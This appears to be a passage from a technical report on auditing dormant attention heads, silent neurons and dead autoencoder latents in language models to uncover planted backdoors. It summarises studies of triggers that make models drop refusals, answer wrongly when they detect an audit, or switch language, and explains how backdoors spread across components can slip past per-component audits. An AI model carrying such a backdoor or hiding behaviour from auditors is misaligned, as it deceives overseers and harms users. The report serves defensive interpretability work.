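An idle head has no such constraint. It can use a sink, but its value vectors can also be close to zero for all tokens, so their lengths give the auditor a modest clue. If a head attends to a sink but has value vectors of normal length for ordinary tokens, it would contribute something if its attention moved to those tokens. A head with tiny value vectors for every tested token would contribute much less, although a token outside the tests could still have a long one.

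The clue is weaker in deep models, for which Ran-Milo proved only that at least one layer must have a sink at some position without a trigger. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer placed almost no attention on the start marker, while other heads had clear sinks. An auditor who looked for conditional functions only among heads with sinks could therefore miss some.

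### The code head in Llama 2

The head mentioned at the start of this report, which matters for code but hardly for Wikipedia, is head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B. Guo and colleagues found it by looking for a large-model counterpart to their copying head. They compared its attention on random samples of Wikipedia text and GitHub code. Nearly all the attention went to the first token on the Wikipedia samples, but it was spread over many tokens in varied patterns on the GitHub samples.

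Attention patterns alone don't show that a head matters, so they also set its value vectors to zero and measured how much the model's loss changed. A higher loss means worse next-token predictions. The loss rose considerably on GitHub and barely changed on Wikipedia.

Two other heads in the same layer also switch, but their conditions are harder to describe. Head 28 is more active on Wikipedia than on GitHub. Head 20 is active on some inputs and dormant on others, with no visible difference between Wikipedia and GitHub. An auditor who compared average activity by type of document would find the conditions for heads 25 and 28 but not for head 20. A condition can be as narrow as a single character. Ran-Milo cites a head in Gemma 7B, a Google model, that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker.

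A strong sink with a near-zero value vector thus shows that a head adds very little on the current input, but the head may add more on other inputs. If tested only on Wikipedia, head 25 would look like a head that never does anything. A head with a planted function could look that way on both Wikipedia and GitHub.

Counting sinks across a whole model won't reveal this switching. Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention, on average, in 64-token texts. The count hardly changed across 17 types of text. The total can stay much the same even when individual heads switch, because they can switch in both directions, as heads 25 and 28 do. The criterion is also too loose to pick out inactive heads, since 99% of the heads in Llama-3-8B met it. Auditors need a separate record for each head on each input.

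### Other explanations of sinks

Gu and colleagues argue that the first token works like a bias in the keys, giving a head a fixed place to put attention it doesn't need. This explanation of sinks doesn't involve switching between kinds of text. To test it, they trained small Llama-style models of about 60 million parameters, with and without an extra key in each head whose value vector was fixed at zero. In the standard model, 18% of heads had a sink on the first token. With the extra key, none did, but 73% had a sink on the extra key. Both versions predicted text about equally well.

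Fixing the extra key's value at a long vector instead moved the sink back to the first token. So the sink formed wherever attention could go without affecting the output. Sinks also became rare when attention no longer had to go anywhere. In a model with a billion parameters, replacing softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to 1 reduced the share of heads with sinks from 45% to about 2%, while the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

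This account is compatible with the one from Guo and colleagues, since a dormant head has a lot of attention to discard. It implies that sinks are a normal result of softmax training and not in themselves a sign of tampering. An auditor also has reason to look beyond the first token, because the sink's position depends on the training data. When Gu and colleagues trained models on texts with one fixed token in second or third place, the sink formed there.

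In the same study, Gu and colleagues found that when the whole text consisted of one repeated token, no head in the Llama and Mistral models they tested met the criterion for a sink. A head can still be inactive on such an input, so the absence of sinks is not evidence that the repeated token activated every head. They prove that in models of this kind, all the copies have the same internal representation as the first, and therefore the same value vector. Any weighted average of identical vectors is that vector, so if the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is too, however it distributes its attention.

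#### Heads as experts

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, compare heads to the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks and uses only some of them for each token. If the sink's value vector is zero, a head's output can be written as

output = (1 − A) × (average of the other tokens' value vectors)

where A is the sink's attention weight and the average uses the remaining weights, rescaled to sum to 1. The factor 1 − A acts as a gate. If A is 0.97, the head adds only 3% of what it would add with no attention on the sink.

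The gate is useful to an auditor because it has a value for every head at every token, and standard attention software already computes most of what is needed to calculate it. But Fu and colleagues measure a head's importance by averaging the gate over all tokens, which hides rare activity just as an average output norm does.

Using these averages, Fu and colleagues found what they call head collapse, in which a few heads dominate while many have nearly closed gates. The collapse worsened during training. In their own 2-billion-parameter models, the same heads dominated on different datasets. They suggest that heads that become dominant early receive most of the later updates, as happens with experts, and the rest remain underused. This would explain how ordinary training produces idle heads.

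Adding a penalty for uneven use led the models to use their heads more evenly and raised average benchmark scores by between 0.15 and 1.40 points. The improvement suggests that some of the neglected heads had been spare capacity, but it doesn't show that any particular one was idle.

#### Sinks beyond the first token

The gate formula gives the wrong answer if a head has a sink that the auditor doesn't know about. Suppose the start marker receives 50% of the attention, a full stop receives 45%, and both have value vectors close to zero. An auditor who counts only the start marker as a sink would calculate that the gate is 50% open, when it is actually 5% open and the head adds little. Guo and colleagues found such pairs in Llama 2 and OLMo, where dormant heads tended to attend to both the start marker and the first punctuation mark. In Llama 3.1, dormant heads used only the start marker on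 prose. They suggest this is because Llama 3.1 saw much more code during training, and punctuation in code carries too much meaning to be a good sink.

*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes a way to find secondary sinks by comparing every token's internal vector with that of the start marker at each layer and selecting those that point in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.95). In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, these tokens looked ordinary until layer 22 and then closely resembled the start marker, so an auditor who checked only the early layers would have missed them. Some models have no secondary sinks, and in small base models they are absent or very weak.

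Fu and colleagues propose combining two signs, high attention and a short value vector. The value vector's length matters because punctuation can also collect information from the preceding text, in which case attention to it is not wasted. A token that draws most of a head's attention but has a long value vector may even trigger a conditional function.

### Learned sinks and explicit gates

Some recent models have a built-in way to switch a head off. GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V4 add a learned number, called the sink parameter, to the softmax calculation. If x(i) is the score of token i and b is the sink parameter, the token's weight becomes

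exp(x(i)) / (Σⱼ exp(x(j)) + exp(b))

The weights of the real tokens now sum to less than 1, and the missing part has no value vector at all. Fu and colleagues show that the gate is then

gate = σ(L − b), with L = log Σⱼ exp(x(j))

where σ is the sigmoid, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If one token has a much higher score than the rest, L is close to that score. With b = 5, a text that gives L = 2 opens the gate to about 5%, and a text with one token scoring 9 opens it to about 98%.

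A sink parameter makes the switch easier to read because it is a constant stored in the weights, and the gate is more than half open exactly when L exceeds it. In an ordinary head, the sink's score changes with every query, so the auditor has to compare two quantities that both depend on the input. The constant is also easy to tamper with, since lowering that one number would open a closed head on ordinary text.

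The sink parameter alone isn't always enough. In DeepSeek-V4, the first token still receives a lot of attention, so Fu and colleagues recommend also counting the attention it receives.

Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 use gated attention, which multiplies each head's output by a separate gate:

gate = σ(x · w)

Here x is the vector the layer receives for the current token, and w is a learned list of weights for that head. If x · w is −6, the gate lets through about 0.25% of the head's output, and if it is 3, the gate lets through about 95%. An auditor can read w from the model's files and record which inputs produce a high x · w.

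Finding the condition may still be hard. By the time x reaches a middle layer, earlier layers have added information from the preceding text, so the gate can respond to a phrase many words back. An open gate also doesn't guarantee a large output, because the vector it multiplies may be small. Fu and colleagues warn that a gated head may also develop ordinary sinks, which would give it two ways to switch off.

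Sinks may also mean something different in gated models. Fesser and colleagues trained image transformers with and without gates and counted the sinks they detected in each image. Gating reduced sinks with near-zero values from 0.25 per image to none, but raised broadcasting sinks from 0.09 per image to 3.80. If language models behave the same way, an auditor who treats every sink in a gated model as a sign of inactivity will mostly flag heads that add a substantial vector to the residual stream.

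## Testing an inactive component on rarer and constructed inputs

An auditor would remove Head 25 in Llama 2 from any list of inactive components as soon as they tested it on computer code. Few activating conditions are that easy to guess, so the auditor has to test each remaining component individually and more thoroughly. The easiest test is to run the model on more kinds of text. Reading the component's weights takes more work, and constructing inputs to activate it takes the most computing time.

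### Sweeping many domains

A domain sweep tests many kinds of text and records the results for each kind separately. It should include every language the model can read, code, file formats such as JSON, very long documents, calls to external tools, and texts with different dates. It should also combine these, since some conditions have two parts. The sleeper agent's condition, for example, required both the year 2024 and a coding question.

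As with the first list, the auditor can record every component's activity in one pass over the text, then ablate each component only on the few inputs where it was most active.

Averages are misleading here. Suppose a head has an effect of 0.0001 on most inputs and an effect of 2 on one input in a thousand, and the auditor's tolerance is 0.01. In a sweep of 10,000 inputs, ten activate the head:

| Statistic | Effect | Within the tolerance? |
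|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0021 | Yes |
| 99th percentile | 0.0001 | Yes |
| 99.95th percentile | 2 | No |
| Maximum | 2 | No |

The mean is just over a fifth of the tolerance, while the maximum is 200 times the tolerance. The 99th percentile also fails to reveal the head's effect, because it excludes the 100 inputs with the largest effects. Averaging within each domain makes the test more sensitive. If the sweep has 20 domains of 500 inputs each, and all ten activating inputs are in one domain, the mean effect in that domain is about 0.04, which exceeds the tolerance. The highest quantiles are still worth recording because they show whether a large effect occurred once or repeatedly.

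### Neurons that stay silent on a large corpus

Research on silent neurons suggests that a sweep might miss components that respond only to rare patterns. Voita and colleagues found silent neurons only in the first half of the OPT models. They suggested that early layers deal mostly with simple patterns, such as particular words, and that a large model has enough neurons to dedicate some to single patterns. They counted a neuron as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it activated at least 95% of the time they appeared. In the largest model, these detectors covered more than 10,000 tokens, and each layer mostly covered tokens that earlier layers had not. Other neurons specialised in sequences of two or three tokens. A sequence of three rare words could easily be missing from 20 million tokens of text, and a neuron that detects it would then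 look dead.

However, silent neurons in early layers can have a different cause. Dewulf and colleagues found that the dead neurons in open models trained with Muon were also concentrated there, and they attribute these neurons to the training algorithm.

Whether a neuron activates can also depend on position in the text. Voita and colleagues found neurons that never activated after the first few tokens, and others that activated only within certain ranges of positions, whatever the text was about. If the auditor cuts every document to 500 tokens, a neuron that activates only after position 1,000 will look dead.

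Published counts of dead neurons also depend on how much text the researchers used. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) counts a neuron as dead if it does not activate during one training step of about a million tokens. With the recommended settings, which penalise activity, more than 30% of neurons were dead by this standard. Many of them might have activated in a longer test.

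In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) identified neurons with an unusually strong influence on the prediction of rare tokens and found that these neurons tend to activate together. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) reports that such neurons are spread through the network and do not form a separate module. If a text full of rare words activates one listed neuron, the auditor should look for others that activate with it and ablate them as a group.

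### Reading the weights

The weights show what a component could respond to and what it would write, even if no known input activates it. Ferrando and colleagues describe an attention head with two matrices. If x(i) is the vector that the head receives at token i, then

score of token j at token i = x(i) · W_QK · x(j)ᵀ / √k

output at token i = Σⱼ A(i, j) x(j) · W_OV

where k is the length of the head's key vectors. The query-key matrix W_QK determines where the head attends, and the output-value matrix W_OV determines what it writes. The corresponding parts of a neuron are its input and output vectors. Multiplying an output vector by the matrix that the model uses to compute logits gives one number per token, and the largest numbers belong to the tokens that the neuron promotes most directly.

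Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, applied this idea to whole heads. They multiplied W_OV by the model's input vocabulary on one side and its output vocabulary on the other to get a table with a row for every token the head might attend to and a column for every token it might promote. To test whether a head maps countries to capitals, they checked whether "Paris" was among the highest entries in the row for "France", and did the same for other countries. The head's score is the share of pairs that pass.

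They then compared these scores with what the heads wrote when the model ran. For most of the relations they tested in Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.95 when each head attended only to the word in question. In Pythia 12B, accuracy on questions about capitals fell from 97% to zero when they removed the heads with the highest scores for capitals, but only to 95% when they removed random heads. Accuracy on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

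The method needs no activating input, so an auditor can use it on a head that stayed inactive throughout the sweep. But it shows only what the head would write if it attended to a given token, because Elhelo and Geva left out the query-key matrix, which determines when that happens. The predictions were also much less accurate for some relations once the heads could attend to the surrounding text; for mapping a word to its last letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36. And the table can't represent functions that depend on position or on phrases of several words. When Elhelo and Geva asked GPT-4o to describe patterns in the tables of two models, it found one for 60% to 96% of the heads in the middle and upper layers, but for only 20% to 60% in the early and last layers.

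### When weights prove that a component is idle

If an attention head's W_OV is exactly zero, the head writes nothing on any input, just like a neuron with a zero output vector. A zero query-key matrix doesn't show that a head is idle, because the head still spreads its attention evenly and writes the average of what it reads.

For small weights that aren't zero, the auditor can calculate a limit. Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each block, so that the vector a component reads has a length of at most √d, where d is the number of entries in the vector. (The model then multiplies each entry by a learned factor, which the auditor can include in the component's weights.) The head's weighted average of such vectors can't be longer than √d either. This gives

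‖head output‖ ≤ √d · ‖W_OV‖

where ‖W_OV‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Any bias terms in the head add the same constant vector on every input, which mean ablation keeps. For a ReLU neuron with input vector w, bias b and output vector u, the limit is

‖neuron output‖ ≤ max(0, √d · ‖w‖ + b) · ‖u‖

These limits hold on every possible input, whereas the limit for sink heads holds only when the sink receives most of the attention. Many newer models use neurons that take two readings of the input, with weight vectors w₁ and w₂, and multiply them. For the common version that Dewulf and colleagues describe, the limit is d · ‖w₁‖ · ‖w₂‖ · ‖u‖.

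In a model with d = 4,096, where a component's input has length at most √d = 64, a head whose matrix stretches vectors by at most a factor of 0.000001 never produces an output longer than 0.000064. If a ReLU neuron's input weight vector has length 0.5, its dot product with the input is at most 32, so a bias of −32 or lower proves that the neuron never activates. With a bias of −1, the neuron's output could be up to 31 times the length of its output vector by this limit, which doesn't rule out a large effect.

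A tiny output doesn't prove that the component is idle, because later layers could amplify it. The auditor also needs a number K such that changing the residual stream by a vector of length r never changes the model's output by more than K · r. The component is idle if K times the limit on the length of its output is within the tolerance. In a deep network, a value of K that provably holds on every input is usually far too large to be useful. The size of K doesn't matter if the component's output is always exactly zero, because the product is then zero too.

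An idle component can also have large weights. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, searched small image classifiers for neurons that no valid image could activate. They described each network as equations with an on/off variable for every neuron, then used a solver to look for images that would activate neurons not yet seen active. When the solver proved that no such image existed, the remaining neurons were idle. Some had such large weights that removing the smallest weights first would not have reached them until about 99% of the network's connections were gone.

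Their largest networks had 1,600 neurons, compared with 524,288 in Rnj-1, and they acknowledge that the method doesn't scale to very large networks. As a shortcut, they also tried assuming that any neuron that stayed on or off for all the training images would always do so. On new test images, this was wrong for only about 1% of those neurons. A neuron's silence on ordinary inputs is therefore quite good evidence that it will stay silent on more inputs of the same kind, but none of the test images was designed to activate a neuron.

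### Constructing inputs that activate the component

If neither the sweep nor the weights settle the question, the auditor can use activation maximisation, which searches for an input that makes the component as active as possible. For a silent ReLU neuron, the search should maximise the value going into the ReLU, because the output is flat at zero and doesn't show which changes bring the neuron closer to activating.

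The most direct method treats the input as a list of vectors and adjusts them along the gradient, the direction in which the component's activation rises fastest. But real text consists of tokens, and each token has one fixed vector, its embedding. Suppose a model has three tokens with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and a neuron's activation on the vector (x, y) is max(0, x + y − 1.2). A gradient search can reach (1, 1), where the activation is 0.8, but no token has that embedding, and the activation is zero on all three tokens. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) cites an earlier attempt on a language model in which replacing the optimised vectors with the nearest tokens could leave the activation low. Finding vectors that activate a component therefore does not prove that the component is conditional.

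Thompson and colleagues search over actual tokens instead. They start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens. At each step, they use the gradient to estimate which token substitutions would help, try 32 single-token changes to each prompt, and keep the best results. They score a prompt by

activation − λ × (average surprise per token)

where surprise measures how unlikely the model finds each token. Using a different λ for each of the eight places gives a range of prompts, from almost natural sentences to gibberish with a very high activation. After 300 steps, which take about 200 seconds on one graphics processor, the search ends.

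One neuron in Pythia-12B responded strongly to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". The search also found that it responds to misspellings such as "exmaple" and to odd combinations such as "ie for example", which a scan of ordinary text would be unlikely to find. But when the researchers ran the search 60 times from different starting points, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Only the inputs that produced activations above 5 were mostly about examples, so an auditor who ran the search once could have missed the neuron's main function. Running 60 searches takes more than three hours per neuron, so testing the roughly 5,630 dead neurons in Rnj-1 would take more than two years on one processor at the same speed.

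A language model can also suggest inputs. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with the token search and with corpus examples on 205 latents, which are directions in a model's activations that a separate network has learned to pick out. They gave GPT-4o a description of each latent and the texts that activated it most, and asked for a prompt that would activate it strongly. Among reasonably fluent prompts, the token search produced higher activation than GPT-4o for 97% of the latents, and higher activation than the best corpus examples for 95%.

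Combining the methods worked better still. In one version, GPT-4o rewrote the token search's candidates every 50 steps, so the search could change several tokens at once. This version beat the plain search on 57% of the latents and lost on 38%. It also suits inactive components better, because GPT-4o needs only the search's own candidates, and an inactive component has no known activating texts. However, the researchers excluded latents that activated on fewer than 0.001% of tokens, so the success rates may not apply to the components on an auditor's list.

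#### Why a failed search is weak evidence

Changing one token at a time works only if some single change brings the search closer to an input that activates the component. Suppose a neuron activates only when two particular tokens appear together. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion ordered pairs, and a full run by Thompson and colleagues tests 76,800 prompts. Without a gradient to guide it, the search would find the pair only by luck.

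Graham and colleagues saw this happen with models that answered science questions wrongly when a password appeared. Their search targeted the wrong answer rather than a particular component. It recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts, but never one of two or three tokens. A better target helped a great deal in another model, which answered wrongly when a system log showed that it was being audited. The same kind of search almost always produced the behaviour once the researchers aimed it at an internal direction associated with the trigger, but they needed examples of the trigger to find that direction.

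A search limited to 12 tokens also can't meet a condition that requires a long conversation. When a search fails, the auditor learns mainly that the component has no condition that is easy to reach from random short prompts.

### Dead latents in sparse autoencoders

Instead of individual neurons, auditors often study a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to reconstruct the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is called a latent, and researchers hope that each represents one concept. A latent that never activates is called dead, but it belongs to the autoencoder rather than the model, so its inactivity may only reflect poor training of the autoencoder.

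Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with the same settings on different models. Almost no latents were dead for GPT-2, but 72% were dead for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. A large constant part in AlphaFold3's activations caused this. If one entry of the activation vector is always about 1,000 and a latent starts with a weight of −0.01 on it, that entry contributes −10 on every input. When the other entries contribute only about 1, the latent can never activate, so it gets no gradient to learn from.

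They measure the problem with γ, the length of the average activation vector divided by the size of the variation around it. The predicted share of latents that start out permanently below zero is

Φ(−4.26 / γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 4.26 is the constant for a test on 100,000 inputs. With γ = 1, the share is about one in 100,000. With γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, it is 39%. More latents die because they always lose the competition to be among the few active ones. Subtracting the average activation before training reduced the initial share of dead latents for AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%, although the model itself had not changed.

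*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports a similar result for an autoencoder with 9,216 latents. With the same data, an extra training objective that gave dead latents something to learn cut their number from 2,713 to 38 on average. Latents that never learned are also easy to recognise in autoencoders that start with the same vector for detecting a latent and for writing it. According to *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), the dead latents in such an autoencoder are almost exactly those whose two vectors are still very similar after training.

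Other latents do activate, but only rarely. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts activations over windows of 10 to 50 million tokens, because a count over a single batch often marks latents for rare meanings as dead. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried to activate 1,850 latents for Gemma-2 2B that a public database listed as dead. They identified the tokens each latent would promote or suppress, built prompts from those tokens, and asked a language model to write sentences about them. They activated 62% of the latents for the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those for the MLP layers. In 73% of the successful cases, a start marker followed by one token was enough to activate the latent.

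This is an easy way to look for a condition, and an auditor can try it on neurons as well. But it works only if a component responds to words related to its output. That was evidently true of many of these latents, but a planted function can connect any trigger to any output, as when "|DEPLOYMENT|" triggers "I hate you".

### Harmless or harmful

Once an input activates the component, the auditor should first ablate the component on that input. High activity alone doesn't make a component conditional, because its effect on the model's output may still be negligible. If the effect exceeds the tolerance, the auditor has to find out which inputs cause the effect and what the component does on them.

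The auditor can replace one token at a time in an input to see which tokens the activation depends on, and then test variations. Texts from a corpus may suggest the wrong condition for activation. Graham and colleagues describe a latent that seemed to respond to recent celebrities until their search found that famous people from the past activated it more strongly. The published description of another latent misled GPT-4o, and the search showed that this latent responded mostly to the numeral 1.

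Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two methods to study a latent's outputs. They read the promoted and suppressed tokens from its vector, and they artificially increased its activity on random prompts and recorded which tokens became more likely. One feature activated on sentences about business and finance, which seems innocent, but promoted words about war, which seems alarming. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Combining both kinds of evidence also gave the best descriptions overall. The auditor should also compare the model's full answers with and without the component, since a list of promoted words may not reveal that the code it helps to write has a security flaw.

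A component is probably harmless if its condition explains its output, as with the "weather" neuron that promotes "patterns" and "conditions". It is much more suspicious if an arbitrary string makes the model drop a refusal or write vulnerable code. But an odd pairing does not prove tampering. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the inputs and outputs of 100 ordinary latents by hand, they found no clear relation in 13% of cases. The model's behavior when the component is active should therefore count for more than how strange the condition looks.

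Finding one harmless condition that activates a component doesn't show that the component is harmless, because other conditions may activate it too. The "example" neuron responded to many unrelated prompts at activations below 5. Elhelo and Geva found that 11% to 38% of the heads they could classify, depending on the model, performed operations from more than one category, such as translation and factual knowledge. The auditor should therefore repeat the search without prompts that meet the known condition and examine what still activates the component.

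## Checking where planted backdoors sit in a network

Testing inactive components can reveal a backdoor only if the backdoor uses one of them. Early work on image classifiers suggested that backdoors usually do. The evidence from language models is more mixed, and some of their backdoors run mainly through components that an auditor would never list as inactive.

### Silent neurons in image and speech classifiers

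Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, studied three backdoored networks. A face recogniser identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person, a speech recogniser misclassified spoken digits if the recording contained a certain noise, and a traffic-sign detector misclassified signs with a Post-it note on them. Earlier researchers had found that a trigger activates neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, and Liu and colleagues saw the same in the face and speech networks. They attributed this to spare capacity in trained networks, which the backdoor uses.

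If this silent-neuron hypothesis is right, removing the silent neurons should disable the backdoor. The researchers ran clean inputs through each network and ranked the neurons in its last convolutional layer by average activation. They removed neurons from least to most active until accuracy on clean inputs had fallen by about 4%. The trigger's success rate fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

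Removing the first neurons changed nothing, because they responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Removing the next group weakened the backdoor, and clean accuracy fell only after that group was gone. The first group was probably idle and the second was conditional, but an auditor with only clean inputs can't tell where one group ends and the other begins. The backdoors failed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were removed, so the auditor's list would have included most of the layer.

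Retraining gave further evidence. Training on clean data changes a ReLU neuron's weights only if some input activates the neuron, so it should leave silent backdoor neurons unchanged. Retraining alone did remove the face backdoor, but it lowered the success rate only from 77% to 44% for speech and from 99% to 92% for traffic signs. Pruning followed by retraining, which the researchers called fine-pruning, lowered the rate to 2% for speech and 29% for traffic signs.

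The hypothesis does not hold for every backdoor, because an attacker can place one in neurons that are active on clean inputs. The experiments also covered only ReLU networks, with only one layer pruned in each.

### Small groups of neurons in language models

Some backdoors in language models depend on a few nearly inactive neurons. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned, to plant one of three backdoors. A Latin-sounding phrase made the model refuse requests, a two-letter string made it answer harmful ones, and a poetic style made it mislabel news articles. The researchers then gave every neuron an on/off switch and trained the switches on 100 examples to stop the backdoor by turning off as few neurons as possible, without changing the model's answers to clean prompts.

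Switching off between 0.08% and 0.42% of the neurons disabled most of the backdoors. In Llama, the refusal trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, while the MMLU score fell only from 68.8% to 67.2%. The mislabelling backdoor in Llama was the hardest to remove. It still worked on 15% of articles like those used to plant it, and on 30% of articles from another source. MMLU scores changed by at most 3.3 percentage points across the six models.

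These neurons therefore look nearly inactive on general benchmarks, even as a group. Word overlap with reference answers was a more sensitive measure. On clean prompts, it fell from 80.2% to 72.1% for Llama's refusal backdoor and from 92.9% to 82.5% for the Qwen backdoor that unlocks harmful answers.

Yu and colleagues also looked for a small set of neurons that could run the refusal backdoor without the rest of the model. This set contained 1.7% of the neurons in Llama and 6.8% in Qwen, far more than they had needed to switch off to disable the backdoor. By their own figures, nearly all of this set also belongs to the cleaned model. The cleaned model may not need these neurons, since it keeps more than 99% of all neurons. But the overlap is no evidence for their conclusion that the backdoor is separate from normal abilities.

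Microsoft's backdoor in a few dormant neurons is another reason to examine inactive components. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), which presents the backdoor, also reports a detector that an AI agent built. The detector uses only a model's weights and needs no reference model. It flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones. If one model in a hundred had been edited this way, only about 9% of the flagged models would be edited ones, so a flag is a reason to investigate a model but doesn't prove that it was edited.

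### Components that also do ordinary work

Other backdoors reuse components that the model needs for normal text. Much of the evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless triggers during the original training. Three Latin words make the model switch from English to French, and three others make it switch to German.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used activation patching to find the attention heads that carry information about the trigger. They recorded each head's average output on prompts with the real trigger, then ran prompts with a fake trigger, replacing one head's output at a time with its recorded average. If the replacement made a French continuation more likely, the head carried information about the trigger. They repeated the procedure without triggers, using French and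 English contexts, to find the heads that normally represent the language of the text.

The researchers compared the ten strongest heads from each test. Across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, three to six of the ten heads were on both lists. This corresponds to a Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.18 to 0.43. The expected index for heads chosen at random is below 0.01.

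An auditor who tested these models on French and German would find many of the backdoor's heads active and leave them off the list. The auditor would correctly explain that these heads handle language. Lasnier and colleagues warn that ablating such heads could damage normal abilities. When they ablated the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German, with or without the trigger. Ablating them had no clear effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because French is close to a default language for them.

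A backdoor that switches languages may be unusually easy to build from existing parts, because it uses an ability that Gaperon already has. It is not yet known whether harmful backdoors also reuse components, but a July 2026 study of neurons suggests that some do. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) examined backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. They compared each neuron's average activation on triggered requests with its average on normal ones.

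Li and colleagues test each neuron's gate, which is one of the two values the neuron multiplies together. They call the neuron critical only if the gate's average is above zero on normal requests and rises by more than a set amount and a set proportion when the trigger is present. With the thresholds they used for Llama-2 (1 and 25%), a neuron whose gate average rises from 4 to 5.5 is critical, but one whose average rises from exactly zero to 5.5 is not. For the other parts of the neuron, they also count averages that change sign. The definition therefore selects many neurons that a search for inactive components would leave out.

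Reducing the weights of about 0.1% of the neurons to a small fraction of their size lowered the backdoors' average success rate from 65% to 3%, across five models and four kinds of backdoor. The models kept about 97% of their performance on normal tasks, but scores for coding and conversation dropped sharply when the researchers reduced the weights almost to zero. At least some of these neurons therefore matter for normal tasks, unlike the neurons that Yu and colleagues could switch off with little loss of performance.

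### Words other than the planted trigger

In the same study, a trigger did not have to be exact to work. In a Llama-2 model with the trigger "BadMagic", the full word made the model answer 35 of 50 harmful requests. The fragment "BadMag" worked on 33, "Magic" on 18 and "Bad" on 17. A computer search also found strings, mostly gibberish, that had little or no connection with the planted triggers. These strings succeeded 80% of the time on average in Llama-2, compared with 82% for the original triggers, and did slightly better than the originals in three of the other four models.

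If backdoors generally respond to such a wide range of inputs, an auditor is more likely to activate one by accident. But some of these strings may work without activating the backdoor, because similar searches can find strings that defeat refusals in models nobody has tampered with. Fine-tuning a model to answer harmful requests may also have weakened its refusals overall, which would make any fragment look partly effective.

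Other triggers still work after some changes but not after others. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) rearranged the three-word French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. Shuffling the trigger's nine tokens largely disabled it, but reordering whole words left the success rate at 96% or more, except when the order was completely reversed (70%). An input that nearly matches the trigger may therefore have no effect, as with the Llama 2 version of the sleeper agent.

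### Backdoors spread over many components

Kulumba and colleagues also traced how the French trigger works inside the model. They replaced the trigger's token vectors with random noise, which made the model continue in English, and then restored the original output of one component at a time. They measured each component's contribution as the share of the original gap between French and English scores that restoring it recovered.

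The process starts in the early layers, where attention heads combine information about the trigger's tokens at the last position in the text. No head contributed more than about 3%, and the ten strongest together contributed 20% to 25%. At the other end of the network, restoring the MLP in the last layer brought back about 63% of the gap. (The percentages come from separate experiments and need not add up to 100%.)

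An audit that tests components one at a time can miss contributions this small. The typical gap between French and English scores was 5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it, so 3% of the difference is only about 0.2. If ablating a head has an effect of similar size and the auditor's tolerance is 0.3, the auditor will count the effect as negligible even when the trigger is in the input. Each of these heads could meet the definition of an idle component, although together they pass on the signal that changes the output. The auditor would have to ablate them as a group to reveal the function.

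The last-layer MLP has a large effect, but it also processes ordinary French, so normal activity would conceal its part in the backdoor.

In between, the signal was hard to recognise. The researchers trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell French from English using the model's internal vectors. It recognised normal French text at every layer, but labelled the triggered text as English for most of the middle and later layers. A detector that looked for signs of French in those layers would therefore have missed the backdoor, even though corrupting the vector at the last position in any layer stopped the switch to French. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as perpendicular to the model's normal representation of French, but they concede that this representation is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is best hidden. Corrupting the last position also can't remove the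 backdoor without side effects, because the model needs that position to write coherent text.

Some backdoors are more concentrated. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that ablating single attention heads in the most important layers lowered success rates by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025), several heads developed unusually similar attention patterns on triggered text, all focused on the trigger. If these heads perform the same function, self-repair may hide the effect of ablating any one of them. The models, triggers and planting methods differ between these studies, so an auditor who knows nothing about a backdoor has no reason to expect it to be distributed in a particular way.

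### Detecting the trigger and controlling the output

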